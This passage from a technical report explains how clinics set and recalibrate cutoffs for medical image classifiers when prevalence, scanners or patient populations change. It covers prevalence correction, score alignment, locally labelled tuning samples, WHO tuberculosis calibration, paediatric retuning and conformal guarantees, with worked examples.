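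The method needs training examples of every class that occurs in the new data and a classifier that performs better than chance, but it does not need calibrated scores. The denominator in the formula is Youden's index, so a weak classifier magnifies random error in the alert rate. Lipton and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes.

Random error is a practical problem in screening. In the worked example with 5% prevalence, 1,000 unlabelled patients and a cutoff of 0.355 give a prevalence estimate with a margin of about ±5 percentage points. A stricter cutoff of 1.95 narrows the margin to ±2.7 points. Even then, a clinic that followed the cost rule and counted a miss as 20 false alarms could have a sensitivity anywhere from 73% to 90%. A screening service with reliable records of past cancers would probably do better to use those instead.

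Expectation-maximisation, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002, uses all the scores instead of a count above one cutoff:

1. Start with the prevalence in the tuning sample.
2. Adjust each new patient's probability with the odds formula.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities and take the average as the new prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

If the tuning prevalence in the worked example is 50% and the true prevalence in a large new sample is 5%, the estimate falls from 50% to 25%, then 15%, then 10%, and eventually settles at 5%.

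In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved that the likelihood this procedure maximizes has no lower peaks where the procedure could get stuck. They also found that the procedure works much better with well-calibrated probabilities. One of their tests used a network that graded diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs. In the original data 73% of the eyes were healthy, and the researchers resampled the test images so that 50% or 90% were. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the correction added when they used 1,500 labelled images from the original source for calibration.

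| Calibration before the correction | 50% healthy | 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Temperature scaling with a constant added for each class | 4.6 | 3.7 |

The added constants matter because temperature scaling alone cannot correct a model that predicts one class too often. Alexandari and colleagues also recommend starting from the model's average probability on the held-out images rather than the share of those images that show disease. With that starting point, the procedure returns the prevalence it started with if nothing has changed at the new site.

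*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a newer estimator that relies less on calibration. It first counts the predicted classes of the images that the classifier is most confident about, then goes through the rest from most to least confident, updating the prevalence estimate after each one. It beat expectation-maximisation on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs. The method assumes that the classifier is confident, and right, about most images, and it counts only the most probable class for each. That could be a drawback in screening, where the classifier gives many women with cancer a predicted probability of cancer well below 50%.

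### Thirty medical tasks with a simulated shift

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) built a full procedure around prevalence adjustment in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* and tested it on 30 public classification tasks, including X-rays, MRI, retinal photographs and endoscopy. The clinic estimates its prevalence and recalibrates the model. It then uses that prevalence to calculate the expected cost of errors, derives the cutoff from the costs, and checks the result on real data from the new site.

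The researchers recalibrate the network by dividing its raw outputs by one number and adding a constant for each class. They fit these values on labelled development images, weighting each image by its class's new prevalence divided by the old. If prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, each diseased image gets a weight of 0.1 and each healthy one 1.9. With two classes, the odds formula amounts to adding a constant to the logarithm of the odds (−2.94 in this example), so a method without added constants can't reproduce it.

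Godau and colleagues imitated a new site by setting aside 30% of each task's images and drawing samples from them in which the most common class was 1 to 10 times as frequent as the rarest. The development test images were divided equally among the classes. Calibration worsened as the samples became less balanced, and temperature scaling alone did not prevent this. The weighted method kept the calibration error close to zero throughout, even when the prevalences it used were slightly wrong.

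Cutoffs tuned on the development images did not stay optimal when the prevalence changed. On the 24 two-class tasks, choosing the more probable class gave an error rate that was 25% lower on average with recalibration than without it. A fall from 8% to 6% would be a reduction of that size. The error rate counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so the gain could be larger or smaller in screening, where a miss is much worse.

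Godau and colleagues found that the tuned cutoffs failed on measures such as accuracy and F1, whose best cutoff depends on prevalence. A cutoff tuned for 95% sensitivity would have kept that sensitivity, because the images within each class came from the same source as before. For the same reason, the experiment shows what the method can do when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds between real hospitals.

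The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), again uses 30 tasks and also finds that data-driven methods can estimate the prevalences accurately and reliably, so clinics without good records can use the procedure. The paper concludes, more cautiously than the 2023 version, that the approach "could contribute to" better decisions.

Few developers seem to make such corrections. Godau and colleagues checked 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used any of the same datasets, and found only one that mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, still says that common development workflows do not handle prevalence shift well enough.

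### Aligning the scores

A new scanner needs a different correction. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, the 2023 paper by Roschewitz and colleagues discussed earlier, proposes one called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. It needs the model's scores on a reference set, such as the images on which the developers chose the cutoff, and its scores on an unlabelled "alignment set" from the new scanner. The method has three steps:

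1. Compute the cumulative distribution of the scores in each set, which gives the share of images at or below any score.
2. Fit a map made of straight-line segments that sends each score from the new scanner to the reference score with the same rank. The median goes to the median, the 90th percentile to the 90th percentile, and so on.
3. Apply the map to every later score from that scanner and compare the result with the old cutoff.

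In the worked example with 5% prevalence, 39% of the reference images score 0.355 or more. After the scanner change lowered every score by 0.8, the top 39% of images score −0.445 or more. The map sends −0.445 to 0.355, so the old cutoff again gives 95% sensitivity and 64% specificity, without requiring a diagnosis for any of the new patients.

For a single cutoff, a clinic would get the same decisions as with alignment by keeping the original scores and choosing the cutoff that restores the old alert rate. Roschewitz and colleagues prefer to change the scores because staff may also use them to judge how certain the model is. In one of their comparisons, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.13 on the reference scanner, 0.29 on a new scanner before alignment, and 0.14 on the new scanner after alignment. Alignment therefore nearly restored the original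 calibration, which was not very good.

### Results on new scanners and stains

The researchers trained a network on 12,285 mammography cases and chose the cutoff where sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 reference cases from Hologic machines. They then tested it on cases from three other manufacturers' machines. For each manufacturer, they repeatedly drew 1,000 cases to fit the map and 2,500 different cases to evaluate it. The table gives the average Youden's index.

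| Scanner | Country | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment more than doubled Youden's index on the Giotto machines and hardly changed it on the other two, but it largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three. The index is nearly flat around its best cutoff, so a moderate imbalance may barely lower it. In the worked example, moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.8 raises sensitivity from 84% to 88% and lowers specificity from 84% to 79%. That shift would matter to a service concerned about its recall rate, but the index drops only from 0.68 to 0.67.

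On tissue slides from two hospitals that used different stains, the index changed from 0.868 to 0.864 and from 0.859 to 0.863, and alignment again largely restored the balance. In mammography, the method also recovered the intended operating point of 90% specificity.

An alignment set of 250 cases, or 1,000 images, was enough to correct the shift on the mammography scanners. With 500 alignment cases, a reference set of 1,000 gave stable results. Many screening sites see 500 women within days, so the method can follow changes over time. In the simulations of gradual scanner replacement and software updates, the researchers fitted a separate map for each scanner every week, using that scanner's images from the previous two weeks. The shift from a sudden software update would therefore go uncorrected in the first week and be only partly corrected in the second.

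The Swiss mammograms described earlier support using separate maps. Blum and colleagues found that the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 6 on Philips units, 17 on Siemens units and 16 on GE units, after adjusting for age, breast density, family history and other patient characteristics. The gap therefore probably came mostly from the machines. Alignment could even out the alert rates, but it could not restore any ranking accuracy lost on the Philips units.

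The Giotto result is the most impressive in the table, but all the Giotto images came from Hungary and all the others from the UK, so the machine and the population changed together. A reviewer raised this in the published *Peer Review File*, and the researchers replied that the method had recovered the intended balance despite any unknown differences between the populations. This is a fair defence of the result, but it doesn't show how well alignment would work where the patients differ more. Some of the researchers also worked at Kheiron Medical Technologies, which developed Mia, and had a commercial interest in a correction that needs no labels.

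### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Each correction can do harm when used on the kind of shift the other is meant to fix. The clinic in the worked example has 5% prevalence and a cost-rule cutoff of 0.97, and it counts one miss as 20 false alarms. In the middle column of the table below, a new scanner raises every score by 0.8. In the right-hand column, the scanner is unchanged and prevalence rises to 20%. The clinic estimates prevalence by confusion-matrix inversion. Each cell gives sensitivity, specificity and total harm per 10,000 patients, counted in false alarms.

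| Response | Scores rise by 0.8 | Prevalence rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cutoff | 97% / 57%; harm 4,400 | 85% / 83%; harm 7,400 |
| Adjust for estimated prevalence | 99.9% / 12%; harm 8,300 | 96% / 58%; harm 4,800 |
| Align the scores | 85% / 83%; harm 3,100 | 71% / 93%; harm 12,300 |

The right correction reduces harm in both columns, and the wrong one does more harm than making no correction. After the change of scanner, the higher alert rate causes the prevalence formula to give an estimate of 43%. The clinic then lowers its cutoff when it should raise it, and flags 88% of its healthy patients. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* also warns that prevalence corrections can drastically worsen calibration and clinical performance when the images have changed.

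A scanner that lowers scores by 0.8 would produce an estimated prevalence of −15%. Because prevalence can't be negative, the clinic could at least infer that something else had changed. Some versions of the method replace negative estimates with zero, which would hide this warning and reduce every adjusted probability to zero.

Alignment fails in the right-hand column because it holds the alert rate fixed. If a cutoff flags 5% of patients and 8% have the disease, it can catch at most 5 of every 8 diseased patients, even if the model ranks all of them above the healthy patients. In the pneumonia example, alignment would lower the January alert rate back to 0.1%, so the model could detect little more than 1 in 100 cases.

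A difference in prevalence does much less damage when the alert rate is far above the prevalence, as it usually is in screening. With the cutoff of 0.355, which flags 39% of patients, a rise in prevalence from 5% to 8% would lower the aligned sensitivity only from 95% to 94%. The difference probably mattered little in the mammography tests, where 2.5% of the reference images showed cancer, compared with 1.8% or 1.9% on the new scanners. But if half the images in the reference set showed disease, the cutoff of 0.355 would flag 66% of the set. Alignment would then lower specificity from 64% to 36% at a clinic with 5% prevalence, even if the scores of diseased and healthy images had not changed.

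Alignment is also falsely reassuring when the disease has become milder. Suppose diseased patients in the worked example score 1 on average instead of 2, with prevalence at 5%. Alignment restores the alert rate of 39% with almost no change to the cutoff, but sensitivity is 75% instead of 95%. The alert rate barely reflects this drop because it depends mostly on healthy patients.

A clinic facing both kinds of shift can combine the corrections if it knows its prevalence from another source. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference set to match the clinic's prevalence, then aligning the clinic's scores to the resampled set. The clinic can't estimate its prevalence from the shifted scores, because both ways of doing so assume that diseased and healthy images score as they did before.

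### A person between detection and correction

One objection to a classifier that changes its own scores is that staff and regulators approved a device that behaved in a particular way. The reviewer who asked about the Hungarian data also asked how an automatic procedure would avoid correcting the wrong kind of shift, and doubted that matching scores could work in general. Mammography machines differ in their X-ray filters, detectors and processing, and the reviewer expected these differences to change the ranking of images as well as their scores.

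On ranking, the researchers replied that the AUC had held up on every new scanner and stain they tested. It had, but the retinal and chest X-ray studies described earlier show that ranking often gets worse at a new site.

They propose waiting, perhaps a few days, between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. They also recommend tracking patients' ages and other characteristics, and say that alignment should not correct scores automatically when the cause is unclear. Their additional experiment supports this caution. When they changed only the prevalence in the tissue data, the corrections to the scores grew with the size of the change. Staff can therefore tell from a large correction that something has changed, but not what caused it.

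Human review should work well for changes that leave a record, such as the software upgrade in Grampian, which was visible in the image files. A gradual change in disease severity leaves no such record, and a reviewer without diagnoses could easily miss it. Roschewitz and colleagues see alignment as a supplement to regular audits against human readers, used to correct scores between audits under a plan agreed with regulators in advance.

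### Newer methods

Later methods try to correct the shift inside the model, before it produces a score. In *Leveraging Shared Feature Representation in Cross-Domain Alignment of Decision Thresholds*, Gal, Thakur and colleagues (2025) use unlabelled patient data from the new site to train a generative model. The model learns a common representation of patients from both sites and brings the two groups closer together, so that the same cutoff suits both. The method aligned cutoffs better on several clinical tasks, and they also derive theoretical bounds on the calibration error. However, they tested the method on electronic health records, and it may behave differently on images.

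The review *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that bringing two groups closer together through purely statistical alignment may fail when the disease itself looks different at the new site. The alignment could then erase a real difference between patients along with the effect of the scanner.

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses tissue imaged on several scanners. Two scans of the same tissue contain the same disease, so any difference between them must come from the scanning. The study corrects embeddings, the lists of numbers a large pathology model uses to describe an image, and uses other regions of the same slide as controls. The correction reduced the distance between embeddings from different scanners by 16% to 39%. Simpler corrections that treat every slide from a scanner alike did about as well in some settings. The study did not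 test cutoffs, so it is unclear how much the correction would improve sensitivity and specificity. But a hospital replacing a slide scanner could rescan a batch of old slides on the new machine and compare the scores directly. This would be harder to do in mammography, because women would have to be X-rayed twice.

All of these methods require an assumption. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled images. Its method remained informative when a scanner or site changed but the relation between images and diagnoses stayed largely the same. For more severe shifts, the study recommends collecting a small labelled sample from the new site to check the model and, if necessary, recalibrate it.

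## Setting the cutoff on labelled images from the site that will use it

A clinic with confirmed diagnoses for some of its own patients can set the cutoff without assuming what kind of shift has occurred. The work takes four steps:

1. Define the patients the classifier will serve and enrol them as they arrive, without picking out clear cases.
2. Establish every enrolled patient's diagnosis, whatever the classifier's score.
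3. Apply a rule chosen beforehand, such as the highest cutoff that finds at least 95% of cases.
4. Check the cutoff on further patients.

Most clinics have plenty of healthy patients for setting the cutoff but fewer diseased ones. The number of diseased patients limits how precisely a clinic can estimate sensitivity.

### How many diseased patients it takes

Suppose a clinic fixes a cutoff and then tests it on 29 diseased patients, and the classifier finds all of them. If the true sensitivity were 90%, the chance of this would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and it would be smaller if the sensitivity were lower. The clinic can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 90%. Claiming at least 95% requires 59 patients without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. The official validation set that Vangala and colleagues replaced contains eight diseased cases, and finding all eight would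 support a claim of only 69%.

At a cancer rate of 0.8%, a screening service needs about 7,400 consecutive women to expect 59 cancers, and about 9,000 to be 95% sure of getting at least that many. Claiming at least 95% sensitivity takes 59 patients with cancer if the classifier misses none, 93 if it misses one, and 124 if it misses two. Claiming at least 90% sensitivity takes 46 patients with one miss and 61 with two.

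The same arithmetic works for choosing a cutoff. If a clinic sets its cutoff at the lowest score among 59 diseased patients, the true sensitivity falls below 95% only if all 59 come from the highest-scoring 95% of diseased patients, which again has a 4.8% chance. With more diseased patients, the clinic can use a higher cutoff and still be 95% confident of reaching 95% sensitivity. The right-hand column gives the typical specificity in the worked example, where healthy scores average 0 and diseased scores average 2.

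| Diseased patients | Cutoff | Women screened at 0.8% | Typical specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Lowest diseased score | 7,400 | 40% |
| 93 | Second lowest | 11,600 | 46% |
| 124 | Third lowest | 15,500 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 39th lowest | 125,000 | 59% |

A clinic that knew the score distributions exactly would get a specificity of 64%. A clinic with only 59 cases needs a wide safety margin, which causes many more false alarms. Nineteen cases would be enough if the clinic only wanted 95% sensitivity on average over many possible samples, but 38% of samples that small would give a cutoff with a true sensitivity below 95%.

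These counts refer to independent patients. Debeaupuis (2025) stresses in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding* that extra cells or tissue patches from the same patient do not enlarge the sample when the decision is about the patient. Likewise, repeated X-rays of one child add less information than the same number of X-rays of different children.

### Choosing and testing on the same patients

Sensitivity measured on the tuning sample is biased, but some results from that sample remain usable. If a clinic sets the cutoff at the lowest of its 59 diseased scores, the claim of at least 95% confidence still holds, because the clinic fixed its rule before looking at the scores. Specificity measured on the healthy patients is also a fair estimate, since their scores weren't used to choose the cutoff. Youden's rule uses scores from both groups, so sensitivity and specificity both tend to be too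 high on the tuning sample.

Trying several classifiers and keeping the best result makes the problem worse. Suppose a clinic tests three classifiers on 29 diseased patients, and each has a true sensitivity of 90%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one finds every case is 13%, compared with 4.7% for a single classifier. A clinic that reported only the best result would overstate its evidence.

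A confidence interval should also include the uncertainty from choosing the cutoff. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 100 images to choose its cutoffs for detecting pneumonia and tested them on others. It calculated one set of intervals with the cutoffs fixed. For another set, it repeatedly resampled both groups of images with replacement and chose the cutoff again each time. This method, the bootstrap, imitates having a different set of tuning images. It can also make the cutoff itself more stable. Chapagai and colleagues used the median of the best cutoffs from 25 resamples.

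A measured sensitivity above the target is weaker evidence than a confidence interval wholly above it. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, one tuberculosis model detected 93.9% of cases in the VinDr-CXR collection, against a target of 95%. Its interval ran from 90.2% to 97.6%, so its true sensitivity could be on either side of the target. Another model detected 97.6%, with an interval from 95.1% to 99.4%, which supports a true sensitivity above 95%. However, its specificity was only 35.4%, and its developers had already used VinDr-CXR images.

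### Combining an enriched sample with routine images

A clinic can reach 59 or more cases by adding known cases to its local sample, but this changes the prevalence and often the mix of disease. The clinic can still estimate sensitivity if the added cases resemble its own, but it can't predict its daily workload from the share of images flagged in the enriched sample.

Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) solve the workload problem in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* by using two sets of images. They measured sensitivity at each cutoff on 563 chest X-rays from an emergency department, selected to include enough of each abnormality and read by six radiologists and trainees. They then measured the alert rate at the same cutoffs by running the software on 15,786 routine X-rays, all the upright ones taken at a Munich university hospital in 2018. Measuring the alert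 rate doesn't require diagnoses for the routine images, and a hospital can draw separate curves for inpatients and outpatients.

Rudolph and colleagues used these curves to set an "optimized" cutoff, lowering it until each further percentage point of sensitivity would raise the alert rate by more than one point. Another radiologist then read 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient X-rays to check the results.

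| Finding and patients | Share with the finding | Sensitivity at vendor's cutoff | Sensitivity at new cutoff | Alert rate at new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, outpatients | 23.5% | 46.8% | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Pleural effusion, inpatients | 46.5% | 76.3% | 93.5% | 59.1% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 23.5% | 53.2% | 97.9% | 69.9% |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 29.0% | 58.6% | 82.8% | 56.8% |

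With the new cutoffs, the classifier found many more cases of fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and of lung tissue filled with fluid or pus (consolidation). For effusion in outpatients, the percentages correspond to finding 41 of 47 cases instead of 22, with 47 false alarms instead of 3. For lung nodules in inpatients, the vendor's cutoff was too low. Raising it increased accuracy from 69.5% to 82.5% without reducing sensitivity.

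Rudolph and colleagues' stopping rule ignores prevalence, which is their own criticism of Youden's rule. Suppose a slightly lower cutoff flags another 1% of diseased patients and another x% of healthy ones. With prevalence π, the alert rate rises by π + (1 − π)x percentage points, which equals 1 exactly when x is 1. Youden's index peaks at that same point, whatever the prevalence. If sensitivity is the same in both sets, their rule is therefore Youden's rule applied to routine images. Rudolph and colleagues describe their cutoff as the upper limit of justifiable sensitivity, and it is more reasonable to use it that way than as a default.

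The method also assumes that sensitivity in the enriched set carries over to routine patients. The study's results count against this, because at the same vendor's cutoff the software found 46.8% of effusions in outpatients and 76.3% in inpatients, perhaps because inpatients have larger effusions. No single sensitivity from the enriched set can be right for both groups. The alert rates are more dependable because they come directly from the hospital's patients. A hospital could use the curves to find which cutoffs produce alert rates its staff can handle, then check sensitivity on its own cases.

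### The tuberculosis procedure

Tuberculosis programmes have the most developed procedure for setting local cutoffs. They use software that scores each chest X-ray, usually from 0 to 100, and people who score at or above the cutoff give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends such software for people aged 15 and over. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains why hospitals and community screening may need different cutoffs. Screening finds disease at an earlier stage, so the same cutoff can give a different sensitivity. Tuberculosis is also less common in screening, affecting fewer than 5% of people screened, compared with 10–20% of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms.

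WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021), a toolkit for tuberculosis programmes, describes how to set a cutoff using local data. "Calibration" here means setting a cutoff, not correcting probabilities. A programme first defines the setting and the people it will screen. It then takes an X-ray and a sputum sample from every participant, whatever their CAD score. An online tool calculates the sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and testing costs at each possible cutoff, using the programme's own figures for population size, prevalence and the price of a test. The programme then chooses a cutoff by weighing missed cases against costs.

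To estimate an expected sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a programme needs 138 people with tuberculosis, according to the toolkit. It would have to enrol 6,900 people to find that many at a prevalence of 2%, or 27,600 at 0.5%. At the toolkit's price of $13 per laboratory test, testing 6,900 people would cost about $90,000.

A case-control study, which selects people with and without tuberculosis separately, needs only 276 participants. WHO warns that such a sample may not represent the people the programme will screen. For example, patients already diagnosed at tuberculosis clinics are unsuitable for setting a community screening cutoff because they tend to be sicker. The programme must also get the prevalence of tuberculosis from another source to calculate costs and predictive values.

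The software has lower specificity in people with HIV and may be less accurate in people over 55 or with lungs scarred by earlier tuberculosis. Setting separate cutoffs for these subgroups multiplies the work. For example, a programme that wants a separate cutoff for people with HIV needs one full set of cases and controls with HIV and another without.

Local cutoffs also need rechecking when the software changes. The Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted international organisation, warns that the same score can mean different things in different products or in two versions of one product. In its preliminary figures for the CAD4TB software, a cutoff of 50 found 97% of cases and avoided 30% of laboratory tests with version 6. With version 7, the same cutoff found 90% and avoided 52%. Version 7 performed better overall, but a TB programme that upgraded and kept its cutoff of 50 would have missed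 about three times as many cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) reports that WHO guidance recommends a short local study to confirm that the cutoff meets its sensitivity target, and another check after any substantial software update.

### A cheaper version in Manila

Many programmes can't afford the full WHO study. The Stop TB Partnership lists three simpler options: choosing a cutoff and keeping it, adjusting it when problems arise, and adjusting it repeatedly according to a plan. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe a planned series of adjustments in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila, where Médecins Sans Frontières screened people from a truck with an X-ray machine.

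The team set its first cutoff without any new diagnoses. Radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people for laboratory tests before the software arrived, so the team used the software to score those 641 X-rays and found that the 224th highest score was 27.03. The team set the cutoff slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases. The laboratory could take about 30 referrals a day from up to 87 people screened, or 35%. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5% of the people screened, and the team raised the cutoff to 28.

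After nearly eight months, the team had enough laboratory results to compare higher cutoffs. The table shows the number of tests and confirmed cases among people who scored at least 28. The last column gives the extra tests per extra case, compared with the next higher cutoff in the table.

| Cutoff | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Extra tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (manufacturer's) | 639 | 252 | – |
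| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 10 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

The team raised the cutoff from 28 to 32, which would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 cases. The manufacturer's cutoff of 60 would have missed 88 (26%), which the team considered unacceptable. At $13 a test, the seven cases scoring between 28 and 32 cost about $750 each to find. A programme with more laboratory capacity might reasonably have kept the cutoff at 28.

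Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97% at the two cutoffs, but these figures may leave out many missed cases, because people who scored below the cutoff gave a sputum sample only if they had symptoms or a radiologist referred them. An earlier national survey had found that 26% of people with tuberculosis had no symptoms. The Manila data can therefore show how many detected cases a programme would lose by raising its cutoff, but not how many more it would find by lowering it. WHO's more expensive procedure avoids this problem by testing everyone.

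The method was practical, though. The project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases, and staff said they had more confidence in the software because they could see the data and adjust the cutoff. The share of screened people found to be cases fell from 4.9% at a cutoff of 28 to 4.2% at 32. The seven missed cases account for only part of that fall, so the people who came for screening had probably changed too.

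### Retuning for children

Shin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, set new cutoffs for using commercial software approved for adults on children. They applied Youden's rule to 4,727 chest X-rays of patients under 19, taken at a South Korean hospital from March to August 2021, and checked the new cutoffs on 2,630 from the following three months. The vendor's cutoff was 15% for every finding. The new cutoffs for children were 11% for pneumothorax (air around a lung), 14% for consolidation, 15% for nodules and 6% for pleural effusion.

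The software already ranked images very well, with AUCs of at least 0.973, but at the vendor's cutoff it found only half the pneumothoraces in the youngest children. According to *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review of such studies, the new general cutoff of 11% raised this only to 60%. With a separate cutoff of 3% for the youngest children, the software found all of their pneumothoraces in the tuning images. This cutoff also raised sensitivity in the later images, but the numbers were small. On portable X-rays, the software found all 20 pneumothoraces in the tuning images at a cutoff of 3%, which supports a claim of at least 86% sensitivity if all 20 came from different children. The later images included only six portable X-rays with a pneumothorax.

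Shin and colleagues used different patients from the same hospital for the two steps. Nazim-E-Alam (2026) moved a model between hospitals, with much worse results, in *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*. The model was trained to recognise pneumonia on 5,824 X-rays of children in Guangzhou, China, where it had an AUC of 0.976 and a sensitivity of 95.1%. On X-rays from Bangladesh, the AUC fell to 0.798, and the model detected only 6.2% of cases at the original cutoff. On X-rays from Vietnam, the AUC was 0.742, and the model detected no cases at that cutoff.

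Nazim-E-Alam then used 163 labelled images from Bangladesh to correct the scores by Platt recalibration, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers. The curve preserves the order of the scores, so it affects decisions in the same way as moving the cutoff. On 2,606 other Bangladeshi images, sensitivity rose to 88.3%, but specificity was 47.9% and the model flagged 78.5% of all images. When the correction was repeated 200 times with different sets of 163 images, it consistently restored sensitivity, but specificity varied widely.

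The published figures imply that about 73% of the images show pneumonia, which partly explains the alert rate of 78.5%. At a clinic where 5% of children had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an alert rate of 54%, which is still far too high for most uses. More labels would probably not have solved the problem, because the cutoff was already close to the best available and the remaining errors came from the model's poor ranking of the images. If the scores of sick and healthy children followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.798 would allow a specificity of only about 50% at that sensitivity.

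### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee for any classifier, however its scores are distributed. To keep the chance of missing a diseased patient at or below α, a clinic takes these steps:

1. Score n diseased patients.
2. Multiply n + 1 by α and round down to a whole number, k, which must be at least 1.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the cutoff.

A new diseased patient from the same source is equally likely to hold any rank among all n + 1 patients, so by the formula given earlier, her chance of being missed is at most α.

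The full method does the same for healthy patients. Suppose a clinic has 19 diseased and 19 healthy patients and sets α at 10%, so k is 2. The second-lowest diseased score is 0.31 and the second-highest healthy score is 0.55. The method labels a new image "healthy" if it scores below 0.31 and "diseased" if it scores above 0.55. For scores in between, it returns both labels, and the clinic can ask a person to read the image. On average, the method mislabels at most 10% of diseased patients and at most 10% of healthy patients. It does not limit how many images fall in between, or guarantee that 90% of the patients labelled "diseased" have the disease.

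Conformal risk control extends the idea to errors that vary in size. Suppose software marks lesions on scans, and a clinic wants it to miss, on average, no more than 10% of a patient's lesions. The clinic has 49 patients with lesions. For each cutoff, it calculates the share of lesions missed in each patient, adds up the shares, adds 1 and divides by 50. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the software misses all of a new patient's lesions.

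| Cutoff | Sum of missed shares | (Sum + 1) / 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 15.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 10.6% |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 9.0% |

The clinic chooses 0.4, the highest of these cutoffs that keeps the result at or below 10%. At 0.5 the software missed 8.8% of lesions in the sample (4.3 / 49), which is below 10% but leaves too little allowance for a new patient. In its basic form, the method works only for an error that never grows as the cutoff falls. The total harm from misses and false alarms can grow as the cutoff falls, so the method can't minimise it directly.

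### When the guarantee fails

Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the tuning patients together with the new patient would not change any probabilities. A new scanner or a milder form of disease breaks this assumption, and several images from one patient can break it too. A change in prevalence alone does not affect the diseased and healthy cutoffs above, because the clinic sets each one within its own group.

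Weighted versions allow for some differences between the tuning sample and the clinic. Suppose half of 100 diseased tuning patients have disease that is difficult to see, while only a fifth of the clinic's diseased patients do. Each difficult case gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, and each ordinary case gets 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. The clinic adds up the weights of the cases below a cutoff instead of counting them. To be safe, it also adds the larger weight, 1.6, for the new patient. The weights of the 100 cases total 100, so a miss rate of at most 5% requires

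(weight of missed cases + 1.6) / (100 + 1.6) ≤ 0.05.

The missed cases can therefore have a total weight of up to 3.48, so the clinic could miss eight difficult cases or two ordinary ones. Without weights, it could miss four cases of any kind. Weighting also reduces precision. In this example, the 100 patients give about the same precision as 74 equally weighted ones.

The weights must be right, and within each group the classifier must score the tuning patients as it scores the clinic's patients. The tuning sample must also contain every kind of image that the clinic sees, because weighting cannot make up for missing kinds. That condition fails badly for the breast slides described earlier, where a simple classifier could tell the Granada images from the development images perfectly.

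A guarantee from an outside hospital therefore applies only to patients like those at that hospital. Suppose a developer sets the cutoff at the 39th-lowest of 1,000 scores from diseased cases there, and is 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 95%. At a clinic where all scores are 0.8 lower, the same cutoff would typically find only 83% of cases. Increasing the outside sample to 100,000 would not help, because the calculation would still include no information about the clinic.

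### Splitting the harm at a new hospital into parts

Debeaupuis proposes a "certificate", an upper bound on the harm that a cutoff does at a new hospital. Debeaupuis argues that conformal methods give an overall guarantee without identifying where a shift raises the risk, whereas the certificate divides the possible harm into parts:

harm at the new hospital ≤ harm measured at the old hospital + sampling error + shift.

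Harm here is the average cost of errors per patient. The shift term is

(C_FN + C_FP) × |π_new − π_old| + C_FN × π_old × D₁ + C_FP × (1 − π_old) × D₀.

D₁ is the difference between the two hospitals in the share of diseased patients who score below the cutoff, and D₀ is the same difference for healthy patients. Both are measured only at the cutoff in use, unlike the largest gap between two distributions.

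In the worked example with 5% prevalence, a miss counts as 20 false alarms and the cutoff is 0.97. The harm at the old hospital is equivalent to about 3,100 false alarms per 10,000 patients. If all scores are 0.8 lower at the new hospital, the shift term adds about 2,600 for diseased patients and 1,200 for healthy ones. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is about 6,900, while the actual harm at the new hospital is about 4,500. The bound is too high because it counts the change in healthy patients' scores as harmful, although lower scores reduce false alarms.

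The bound can be too loose to use when prevalence changes. If prevalence rises from 5% to 20% and the scores stay the same, the actual harm is about 7,400, but the bound is about 34,600. Calling every patient positive would cause a harm of 8,000.

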